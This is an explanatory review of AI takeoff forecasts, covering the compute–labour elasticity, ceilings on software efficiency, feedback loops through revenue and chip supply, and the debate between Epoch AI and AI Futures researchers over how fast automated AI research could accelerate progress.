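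### What the elasticity implies for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu also derive the condition for explosive growth in software on fixed hardware once AI can replace human researchers. In the notation of the Jones equation, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, their results are:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × r > 1 |
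| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is below 1, the fixed amount of compute eventually limits research effort, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because it would mean that human researchers alone could cause an explosion.

These conditions describe the long run, and progress could still speed up a great deal before compute became the limit. For instance, the one baseline estimate below 1 is 0.89. At that value, with equal weights, unlimited labour could make research about 300 times as productive.

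When σ is exactly 1, the result depends on compute's share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate this share from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. After adjustments, they get about two thirds. Multiplying r by the remaining third lowers their central estimates for three areas of AI from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, too low for an explosion. Doubling these reduced estimates to account for smarter AI, as Davidson does, would give 0.8 to 1.3. Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 already includes a reduction for compute, but they assume that compute's share is only one half.

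### Whether experiments must grow with the frontier

Whitfill and Wu do not know which of their versions is right. The baseline has better data, but the estimate changed completely when they accounted for the size of training runs, which should not have happened if the baseline described research correctly.

The frontier version depends much more on the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute. A ratio that is wrong by the same factor everywhere would not matter, but one that has changed over time could bias both estimates. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so a ratio of one third may not fit every company. A constant ratio also implies that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could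 make the frontier estimate badly wrong.

The history of AI progress is also hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. Davidson argues that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If progress depended on that number, it should have slowed, but it did not. A commenter replied that an individual company could still have run as many such experiments as before, because its research budget grew along with its training runs. Even then, progress should have slowed if ideas were getting harder to find and extra staff could not help. Since it did not slow, either extra staff did help or researchers learned more from smaller experiments.

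The dispute therefore depends largely on how much small experiments reveal about large training runs. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and more research might improve the methods, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give some support to each side. Small experiments would have been enough to find most refinements to the Transformer, because their benefits barely depended on scale. But a company that ran only small experiments would have underestimated the Transformer itself, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

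### Surveys of researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland approached the question by asking how much researchers would slow down with less compute. They used two informal polls for AI 2027:

- On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times.
- On Slack, six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18 times for the same question. With a tenth of their compute, they expected to work at 60% of their current speed, with answers from 20% to 100%.

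Safety research probably needs less compute than work on the largest models, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute, because people who work 30 times as fast on the same chips have a thirtieth as much compute for the same amount of work. They estimated the resulting pace at 22%. Multiplying that by 30 gives a speed-up of about 7, which they used to estimate the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher.

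The published 22% appears to be an arithmetic error. The formula raises 0.4 to the power of log(30)/log(10), or about 1.48, which gives 26% and a speed-up of nearly 8. The choice of 40% affects the speed-up more than this error does. The speed-up would be 14 with the poll's median of 60%, and just under 3 with its lowest answer of 20%.

The polls are also weak evidence about σ. The extrapolation assumes that each tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same proportion, which is true only if σ is 1. If σ is instead about 0.7, as in manufacturing, and a tenfold cut still slows research to 40% of its original speed, the 30-fold speed-up in labour makes research 6.4 times as fast instead of nearly 8. That difference is small for such a rough estimate, but it grows with larger increases in labour. If people worked 1,000 times as fast, research would be 64 times as fast with σ at 1 but only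 14 times as fast with σ at 0.7. With σ at 0.7, research could never be more than about 19 times as fast, however fast people worked.

The Slack answers weakly suggest a low elasticity. The researchers expected that losing nine tenths of their compute would slow them considerably, but that having ten times as much would barely help. Complements behave this way, because extra compute is of little use without more labour. Still, these are six people's guesses about their own projects, and none had reorganised their work around scarce compute.

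### Doing more with each experiment

A company with abundant AI labour would have several ways to save compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to check experiments for bugs before they start, monitor them throughout and stop them once the result is clear. Companies now often leave even medium-sized experiments running unmonitored overnight. AI could also run smaller experiments or shift effort to work that needs little compute, such as theory or the software tools around a model. Davidson argues that only one of these routes has to work, because researchers will move to whichever depends least on compute.

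Sceptics reply that most of these savings happen only once. After the company has removed the waste, they argue, progress again depends on how many experiments it can run, and each new idea takes more experiments than the last. But Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, the company can run twice as many experiments at that level. This helps less if the experiments have to use models about as capable as the best ones.

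Another objection relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If part of a job cannot go any faster, it limits the speed-up of the whole job. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, doing everything else 100 times as fast makes research only 1.98 times as fast. With equal weights, the substitution formula gives the same result when σ is 0.5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland correctly reply that better-chosen experiments speed up progress even if each takes as long as before. But the speed-up depends on how much better AI can get at choosing experiments, and improving that skill may itself require experiments. In the discussion of Davidson's post, a commenter argued that research taste comes from experience at the frontier and goes out of date as the frontier moves. Davidson answered that AI systems could pool their experience. If a step forward takes 1,000 experiments, a human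 expert might learn from ten, while an AI could learn from all of them. This would give AI better taste from the same number of experiments, though the number would still limit how fast it learned.

Another commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median. The commenter argued that this company would probably progress much more slowly than OpenAI, and that it would be a strange coincidence if better and faster researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson replied that a believer in the bottleneck could accept the coincidence, because the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas today's researchers say they want more. But he doubted that the chips would go unused, because even slow researchers could use them to search automatically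 through many designs.

### Proposals for controlled experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and comparing how much each group improves the software. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Cost is an obstacle, because testing an algorithm at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one, which few organisations can afford.

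Gundlach and colleagues have carried out part of the second proposal, though only with small models. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with randomised compute budgets. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 estimates of σ inconclusive and still listed such an experiment among the data they wanted from AI companies. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, leaves a full account of compute's role in research to later work.

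Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper substitutes. One is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would have to be very precise, because in the formula with equal weights, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2.

A company could also run the randomised experiment with AI agents in place of human researchers. It could then increase labour a hundredfold without adding chips for experiments, which would be impractical with human staff. The same three elasticities imply outputs of 2, 10 and 30 times the original level, so even a rough measurement could tell them apart. The result would apply only to the kinds of research that the agents could already do.

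## Estimates of the ceiling on software efficiency

A company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep doubling its software efficiency forever. But if r stays above 1, the equations give infinite efficiency by a definite date, so every modeller has to choose a point at which the equations stop applying.

Ord compares this to exponential growth, which often turns out to be the start of an S-shaped curve. An effect that is too small to notice at first, such as overcrowding in an animal population, eventually stops the growth. The equations for an explosion could still be useful if the limit is many orders of magnitude above the start, because they might describe most of the gain in capability even if they hold only for a short time.

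A ceiling limits the size of an explosion, and also its speed if returns fall on the way up. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually drop below 1, and that nobody knows how much progress would come first. Their example of a tenfold acceleration keeps r constant for about 8.5 doublings, which make software 360 times as efficient. If growth instead slowed as software approached the ceiling, as it does in GATE, research at the same point would be only 3.6 times as fast as at the start if the ceiling were GATE's default, and 7.9 times as fast if it were the Full Takeoff Model's.

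### The values that modellers chose

| Model | Room for improvement | Counting from | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, default | 10^4 | Start of 2025 | 13 |
| GATE, suggested range | 50 to 10^8 | Start of 2025 | 6 to 27 |
| Full Takeoff Model | 10^12 | 2020, if it matches the model's training requirements | 40 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 10^6 to 10^16 | AI that can do all of a company's research | 20 to 53 |

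How much room remains depends on each ceiling's starting point. If the Full Takeoff Model's ceiling counts from 2020, and efficiency grew by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after that, about 33 of the 40 doublings remained in 2025. Software could reach GATE's default limit much sooner, in about five years at Epoch AI's late-2025 estimate of 6.3-fold growth a year, perhaps before AI had taken over AI research.

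Erdil and colleagues call their estimate of the ceiling in *GATE* highly speculative and offer three rough arguments for it. Their table of settings gives 10,000, but the accompanying explanation gives 100,000, which would allow about three more doublings.

The first estimate comes from image recognition. A theoretical result suggests that a system could sort pictures into 1,000 categories with as few as 40,000 parameters, and that training it might take about 10^11 FLOP. A leading system used 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so training efficiency could improve by ten orders of magnitude. But the calculation in effect assumes that the system learns each category from a single picture, and it covers only one narrow task.

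The second argument, a comparison with the human brain, gives twelve orders of magnitude. The third extrapolates from algorithms for language and vision, which improved by about four orders of magnitude after 2014. Erdil and colleagues think another four are more likely than not. Only this third argument gives a number close to the default, and it supports 10,000 as a gain that software will probably reach, not as a limit. GATE's default therefore looks low by its developers' reasoning.

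### The efficiency of the human brain

Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Davidson's median estimate for training AGI with 2020 algorithms is 10^36 FLOP. Software that learned as efficiently as a brain would therefore need 10^12 times less computation, which matches the ceiling in the Full Takeoff Model.

The brain is good evidence that such efficient learning is physically possible. The size of the gap is much less certain, because it depends on Davidson's guess about how much training compute AGI needs. If AGI needs only 10^31 FLOP, as in one of his alternative runs, the gap shrinks to seven orders of magnitude, because AI that is easy to build would be closer to the brain's efficiency from the start. The comparison also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain. Leaving evolution out is fair if it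 resembles algorithms research more than training, but in that case researchers might have to do a great deal of work to close the gap.

Davidson and Houlden allow for software more efficient than the brain. Discussing their paper on the forum LessWrong, one of Forethought's authors said they had interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain's efficiency and how large the gains might be, then asked others to review the results. They included further fundamental improvements after a reviewer suggested them, because leaving them out would have biased the estimate downwards.

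A rough calculation shows how much depends on those interviews. Suppose a company uses 10^29 FLOP, the figure in Davidson's retraining example, to train the first AI that can do all of its research. Matching the brain's efficiency would cut that by five orders of magnitude. The bottom of the range, six orders of magnitude, requires software ten times as efficient as the brain, and the top requires software 10^11 times as efficient.

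The same author accepted that the range was too narrow and that a wider one would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. Extending the range down towards GATE's default would also put more probability on small explosions.

If r starts only slightly above 1, it falls below 1 well before software reaches the limit, even when the limit is distant. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily to zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, their median, it drops below 1 after one order of magnitude of improvement when the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and after 2.7 when the limit is 16 away. If r starts at 3.6, the top of their range, it stays above 1 for 4.3 orders of magnitude with the nearer limit and 11.6 with the farther one.

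### Reasons to expect a lower ceiling

A company could achieve far less on fixed hardware than is physically possible. One reason is that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, as Chan and colleagues report. AI can also learn from its own attempts, but this works best where it can check the results quickly, as in mathematics and coding. AI research may be similar, since agents can test a change and see whether it helps. In biology, feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments.

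The ceiling might therefore be high for AI research and much lower for other subjects. That would matter most for the last step in AI 2027, where a superintelligent AI researcher has to become superhuman at everything else. Still, people become experts after reading far less text than a language model is trained on, so a shortage of text limits today's methods more than it limits software in general.

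Some past gains depended on larger training runs. GATE's third argument assumes that four more orders of magnitude will follow the last four, but companies were adding chips throughout that period. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models. If algorithms would have contributed only that much without more compute, the same extrapolation gives a further factor of 100 instead of 10,000. This lower figure assumes that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not find other kinds of improvement.

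Erdil and colleagues add that many standard algorithms already run about as fast as is mathematically possible. This shows that software has limits, but it is weak evidence of how close learning systems are to theirs.

### The plateau of AI 2027's progress multiplier

AI 2027's takeoff forecast sets no ceiling on software efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead consider how high the progress multiplier can go. It is 2,000 when superintelligence arrives, and in the scenario it reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. They agree that it must level off somewhere but say they put little effort into estimating where, because the scenario would be much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000.

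Their formula suggests that a plateau hardly matters unless it is below a few hundred. A plateau at 1,000 barely changes the total of ten months for the three gaps, while one at 250 raises it to 13 months, one at 100 to 20 months, and one at 25 to about five years. This calculation assumes that AI keeps getting closer to superintelligence after its research stops speeding up, but a real limit might stop both.

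The case for a high plateau starts from differences between people, which are much larger than the roughly threefold gap in taste within a company. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that the median researcher at a leading company is 3 to 10 times better than the median AI researcher worldwide, and that the average person could hardly do such research at all.

They guess that a thousand or a million Earths would produce someone with ten times the taste of today's best researcher. They base this on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has already lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. By analogy, the best possible human researcher might be as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary peers.

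One can check the factor of ten against their own assumption that research ability within a company follows a lognormal distribution. Suppose ability across the whole field is also lognormal, the field has 50,000 researchers (a guess from GATE), and the best has 10 to 32 times the taste of the median. The best researcher from a thousand Earths would then have two to three times the taste of today's best, and the best from a million Earths would have four to eight times. Their guess of ten is a little high but not unreasonable, given that the spread comes from a survey of eight people and a guess.

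However, a factor of ten only raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. Reaching 2,000 requires AI with 80 times the taste of the best human, and reaching 1,000,000 requires 40,000 times. For these higher multipliers, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on the much larger range of possible AI designs, which could have bigger networks than the brain and better learning methods. Variation among people, who all have roughly the same kind of brain, is little help in estimating how much taste such designs would gain. They compare themselves to a caveman who finds the sea getting too deep to stand in and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

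The figure of 1,000,000 is also hard to interpret as a speed. The multiplier compares AI with people working without AI, so it is infinite for any discovery that people could never make. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading the figure as a loose average of fields where AI is 1,000 times as fast and fields where the multiplier is far higher or infinite.

### When the ceiling matters

The next table shows how many months software takes to become 1,000 times as efficient (about ten doublings) if the first doubling takes one month. The calculation uses the simple formula for the doubling ratio, b = 2^(1/r − 1), and lowers r by the same amount with each doubling so that r reaches its final value at the ceiling.

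| Behaviour of r | Starts at 2, ceiling 10^4 | Starts at 2, ceiling 10^12 | Starts at 1.2, ceiling 10^4 | Starts at 1.2, ceiling 10^12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Falls towards 1 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Falls to 0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 48 | 7.9 |

If r stays fixed, the ceiling has no effect until software reaches it. If r falls towards 1 but not below it, each doubling still takes less time than the last, and the choice of ceiling changes the total time by less than two weeks. The ceiling matters most when it is low and r starts just above 1 and falls to zero. Progress then begins to slow after only a few doublings, and a takeoff that would have taken months takes four years.

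A low ceiling can also put superintelligence out of reach. If the ceiling is 10^4, software can never become a million times as efficient, whatever the value of r. Whether superintelligence would need that much improvement is uncertain, but the AI Futures Model allows a rough estimate. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes research taste about 1.8 times as good. AI 2027 requires an 80-fold gain in taste to go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, so software efficiency would have to rise by 7.7 orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters imply a rise of about five orders of magnitude.

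Both figures are above GATE's default ceiling and below the Full Takeoff Model's. With Lifland's parameters, a gain of four orders of magnitude would improve taste about tenfold, which is enough for a superintelligent AI researcher but not for superintelligence. GATE would leave even less room for improvement by then, because its ceiling is measured from 2025. The estimate may be too pessimistic, since it includes only taste and not the extra copies that could be run with more efficient software. It also extrapolates a trend from the human range far beyond the best human researcher.

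## Revenue, investment and chip supply

When work on algorithms stops producing gains, an AI company can still progress by adding chips, and AI can help it get them. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power. AI can also do research on chip design and could later help run chip factories.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two hardware loops are slower, however, because a new chip needs a design, a factory and a data centre before it can be used for research.

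The takeoff models treat these loops very differently:

| Model | What determines the supply of chips | Does AI speed up chip research? |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | A planner who invests whatever share of world output is worthwhile | Only by raising the research budget |
| Full Takeoff Model | Investment that accelerates once AI can do 6% of tasks | Yes, AI does part of the research |
| AI 2027; Davidson and Houlden | Fixed stock during takeoff | No |
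| AI Futures Model | Growth projected in advance | No |

### Loops that are too weak on their own

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the feedback loops in a single economic model. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

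Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the condition depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each kind of research, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is only 13%.

A simplified calculation with numbers from earlier models gives almost the same threshold. In the Full Takeoff Model, the return to research is 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Erdil and colleagues estimated a return of about 0.25 for the American economy. Labour earns about half of all income. Suppose AI has automated a share f of tasks in every sector, and the AI workforce grows by 1%.

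1. The total amount of work done in each sector rises by f%.
2. Software research eventually raises efficiency by 1.25 × f%, and hardware research raises computation per dollar by 5 × f%.
3. The extra work also raises the output of goods and services by f%, once ordinary investment has caught up. Better technology outside AI adds another 0.5 × f%. If spending on chips grows in line with output, it rises by 1.5 × f%.
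4. The size of the AI workforce depends on spending on chips, computation per dollar and software efficiency multiplied together. The percentages therefore add up, to 7.75 × f%.

If the total is above 1%, the original increase leads to a larger one, and growth accelerates. This happens when f is above about 13%. At that threshold, software contributes 0.16 percentage points of the total, hardware 0.65 and higher output 0.19.

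Hardware contributes most because its returns have diminished slowly. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research contributes several times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in goods production. They also find that growth is highly sensitive near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's steady growth rate.

In another example from Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The simplified calculation shows how so little automation elsewhere could matter. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, the return to software research from taste alone is 0.79, so software progress slows down. Automating 5% of everything else adds 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.33, which brings the total to 1.1.

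Acceleration can still be slow when the total is above 1. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just past this threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth.

They also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If it is lower, adding AI workers to the same tasks helps less and less. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks, and each of those tasks gets 100 times as much labour as a task done by people. With the bottleneck parameter from the Full Takeoff Model, 1% more AI labour then raises combined output by only 0.015%, compared with 0.13% with an elasticity of 1.

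Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The speed of automation is therefore a crucial assumption, which the 13% threshold does not specify. The six-year figure does not account for bottlenecks.

### When software progress fizzles out

More chips make little difference to a software explosion that is over in a few months, but they can matter a lot if software progress is slowing only gradually, as in the median case of the AI Futures Model.

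With Lifland's December parameters, each tenfold gain in software efficiency slows software progress by about 14%, because AI's research taste doesn't improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Larger training runs also improve taste. If training compute grew 3.3-fold a year, this growth by itself would improve taste by about 34% a year. That would keep progress accelerating as long as software efficiency was rising less than about 80-fold a year. If training compute grew by only 50% a year, progress would accelerate only if software efficiency was rising less than about 4.5-fold a year. This rough calculation leaves out the benefit of more compute for experiments.

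The AI Futures Model leaves out any extra growth in computing power that AI itself might cause. Mainly for this reason, Lifland puts the chance of a takeoff within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. Most of his adjustment is to takeoffs lasting between one and three years, whose probability he raises from 17% to 30%. This fits the idea that hardware needs time to respond, although Lifland thought even one year might be enough for a substantial effect.

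AI Futures Project also thinks its model underestimates the probability of takeoffs shorter than ten years, for the same reason. Halstead considers takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely once one accounts for AI's help with hardware.

These adjustments are judgements, because none of the forecasters has published a version of the model in which AI designs chips or pays for factories. The additional 17 percentage points come from Lifland's view of how quickly those industries could respond.

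### Revenue and investors' money

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop from capability to revenue to chips can operate within a single company, even before AI transforms the economy. As its AI improves, the company earns more and can afford more chips, and they consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

In December 2025, AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate of about threefold annual growth, with Anthropic as an exception. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years by August 2026. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

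Revenue and computing power have thus grown at similar rates, but Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance most of their spending with outside investment. The loop currently depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so spending can far exceed revenue. The loop could also weaken quickly if investors became less optimistic, even while the technology kept improving.

There is much less evidence of a loop through the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues report a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Output growth of that size would pay for very few additional chips. However, output statistics can miss some of AI's value, and chatbots appear to be worth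 far more to their users than companies earn from them.

### Revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use revenue to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. They guess how much the leading company will be earning when AI can do all of its coding, then find the corresponding score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by extending the past pattern, in which revenue grew tenfold for every 15 points.

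The forecast ties revenue to capability instead of to the date, so projected revenue depends on the pace of AI progress. The capability index and projected revenue both rise more slowly if data-centre construction slows, and faster if AI speeds up research.

The forecasters acknowledge that revenue also depends on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margin from serving them. Even if both stayed the same, revenue might not keep growing exponentially with the index. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, the fit implies tenfold annual revenue growth, but the forecasters expect a slowdown, and their median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold.

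The fit also gives a rough idea of how strong the revenue loop might be. Leaving out data and experiments, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for accelerating progress is:

strength of the software loop + v > 1

Here v is the percentage by which revenue rises when training compute rises by 1%. The condition assumes that a company's computing power grows in proportion to its revenue. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points to the index. According to the fit, a 4.5-point gain doubles revenue, so v is almost exactly 1. Any help from the software loop would then make progress accelerate.

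That is probably far too optimistic. Revenue and capability have risen together over time, so the fitted effect of better AI includes sales that came from wider adoption, more marketing or more chips to serve customers. A whole industry also cannot expand, as one company can, without much effect on the price of chips.

AI revenue also cannot outgrow the economy for long. AI Futures Project calculated that revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, around the end of 2031. It gives this extrapolation some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

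### How quickly supply can respond

It takes years to turn investment into working chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. Data centres that need more than a gigawatt of power also usually take several years. A 1.2-gigawatt expansion in Abilene, Texas, was due two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, had a lead time of four to five years.

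If AI takes over research and reaches superintelligence within a year, nearly all the chips it uses will come from orders and construction that began beforehand. The AI Futures Model projects chip supply in advance, which is a good approximation in that case. The approximation becomes less accurate the longer takeoff lasts, because factories and data centres planned after takeoff started begin to open. AI might shorten some of the delays, but it would first have to speed up construction and power supply as well as research.

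Slower growth in chip supply would also delay the start of takeoff. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the effect using OpenAI's forecasts of its computing budget up to 2030. With the expected slowdown in spending growth, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay tends to be greater for longer tasks. The paper presents this scenario mainly as an illustration. Time horizons grew faster in 2026 than many forecasters had expected, so the four-year delay is more informative than either date.

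### Which model's investment path looks most realistic

Actual investment has fallen far short of GATE's path, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge. GATE may also overstate how quickly chip costs rise when supply expands. By default, it assumes new chips become ten times as expensive if the stock doubles in a year, but the actual stock of AI computing power has more than tripled every year since 2022. Better chips account for part of that growth, and the AI industry may have been small enough to take production capacity from other products. Taking more capacity will be harder as AI uses a larger share of the world's chip factories.

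Actual spending looks more like the ramp-up in the Full Takeoff Model, where growth eventually slows. The AI Futures Model also projects slowing growth in computing power, and OpenAI's spending forecasts suggest a similar slowdown.

However, compute has grown faster in reality than in Davidson's model. In his simplified calculation, effective compute, which includes gains from software, grows about fivefold a year at the start of the ramp. Training compute alone has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. That growth began long before AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, so a sudden "wake-up" may not be coming.

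## The public argument between AI Futures and Epoch researchers

Advanced AI could transform the world by speeding up AI research or by doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that ordinary jobs will matter more. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer their three main arguments in AI 2027's takeoff forecast.

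### How much research contributes to growth

Erdil and Barnett start from American statistics for 1988 to 2022, when labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of that growth came from giving workers more machinery and other capital. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points to private companies' research, and Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research, so research explains about a fifth of the growth. Better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

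Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more research. On these figures, doubling all labour would raise output by 52%, and doubling research by about 9%. They accept that AI that only did research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they expect broad automation to add more, and think it could make the economy grow ten times as fast as today.

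Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that automated research could still bring huge gains in ability quickly, which is compatible with this. AI research is such a small part of the economy that it could become 25 times as fast with little immediate effect on productivity statistics. Research's share of past growth is therefore weak evidence about the speed of takeoff.

The same figures also suggest that the first AI workers might be most useful in research. Erdil and Barnett report that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If research labour has a fifth of the effect on output for a twentieth of the spending, an extra dollar spent on it could achieve up to four times as much. They point out that companies have little reason to act on this, because most of the benefit of their research goes to others. That objection is weaker for an AI company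 improving its own AI, since it can use a better algorithm before its competitors learn of it.

### Whether AI research is a special case

Erdil and Barnett consider a software intelligence explosion about as likely as not if research needs only researchers. But they expect a shortage of experiments to stop it early, partly because of the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, though Davidson disputes its relevance. They also note that, among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, both three- to fourfold a year.

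Their other evidence is that earlier automation never caused an explosion. Software libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have taken over parts of researchers' work, with only modest effects on the pace of research. Erdil and Barnett admit that all this evidence is of low quality and that an elasticity of 1 or more is possible, but they treat an explosion as unlikely by default.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments and data limit progress, but they still expect the return to research, r, to stay well above 1. The record of earlier automation is not strong evidence against them, because they too expect automated coding to have a limited effect, making research only five times as fast. Most of the later speed-up they predict comes from AI that chooses better experiments, which libraries and laboratory equipment could not do. The matching growth rates are also ambiguous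 evidence, because companies were hiring more researchers while they bought more chips.

### Which jobs AI will automate first

Erdil and Barnett argue that fully automating research requires many different abilities. They examined 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and concluded that much of the work involves handling physical objects or managing complex projects on a computer.

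They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have automated a large share of routine jobs. They therefore expect several disruptive waves of job losses and a profound change in public opinion before AI causes explosive technological progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that AI research takes broad abilities that would transfer to other work. But they expect companies to automate it early, because companies have strong incentives, can easily get the training data, and need AI to do only cognitive work. They add that coding has so far been one of the jobs most susceptible to automation. Medical scientists are a poor comparison for AI researchers, who do not prepare tissue samples or handle toxic materials. Part of Erdil and Barnett's argument still applies, though, because both jobs require coordinating with colleagues and keeping long projects on track.

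In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the time from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four years and 75% that it takes less than ten. In most of his scenarios, superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. Erdil and Barnett's sequence is nearly the opposite, although Alexander's median of four years would leave time for a lot of disruption.

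### Forecasts from both sides

Kokotajlo and Erdil had compared forecasts in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023 with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. Each estimated how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people were then doing fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

In March 2025, Epoch AI released a podcast debate between Erdil and Barnett. Barnett said that Erdil had the most conservative timelines at Epoch and that his own were close to the most aggressive. He guessed that Anson Ho, who later wrote about GATE with Potlogea, had timelines similar to his own. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, Erdil said in about 35 years, and Barnett said in 10 to 15.

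Barnett's median estimate was that economic growth would exceed 30% a year in about 20 years or slightly more. He expected AI with the necessary abilities sooner, but was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as people at everything would cause such rapid growth.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
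| Cotra | November 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2036 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2063 |
| Erdil | March 2025 | AI can do any remote job | 2055 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Erdil | March 2025 | Growth above 5% a year | 2060 |
| Barnett | March 2025 | Growth above 5% a year | 2035–2040 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
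| Lifland | Early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2035 |

(Most of these dates come from adding the number of years in the forecast to the date on which the person made it.)

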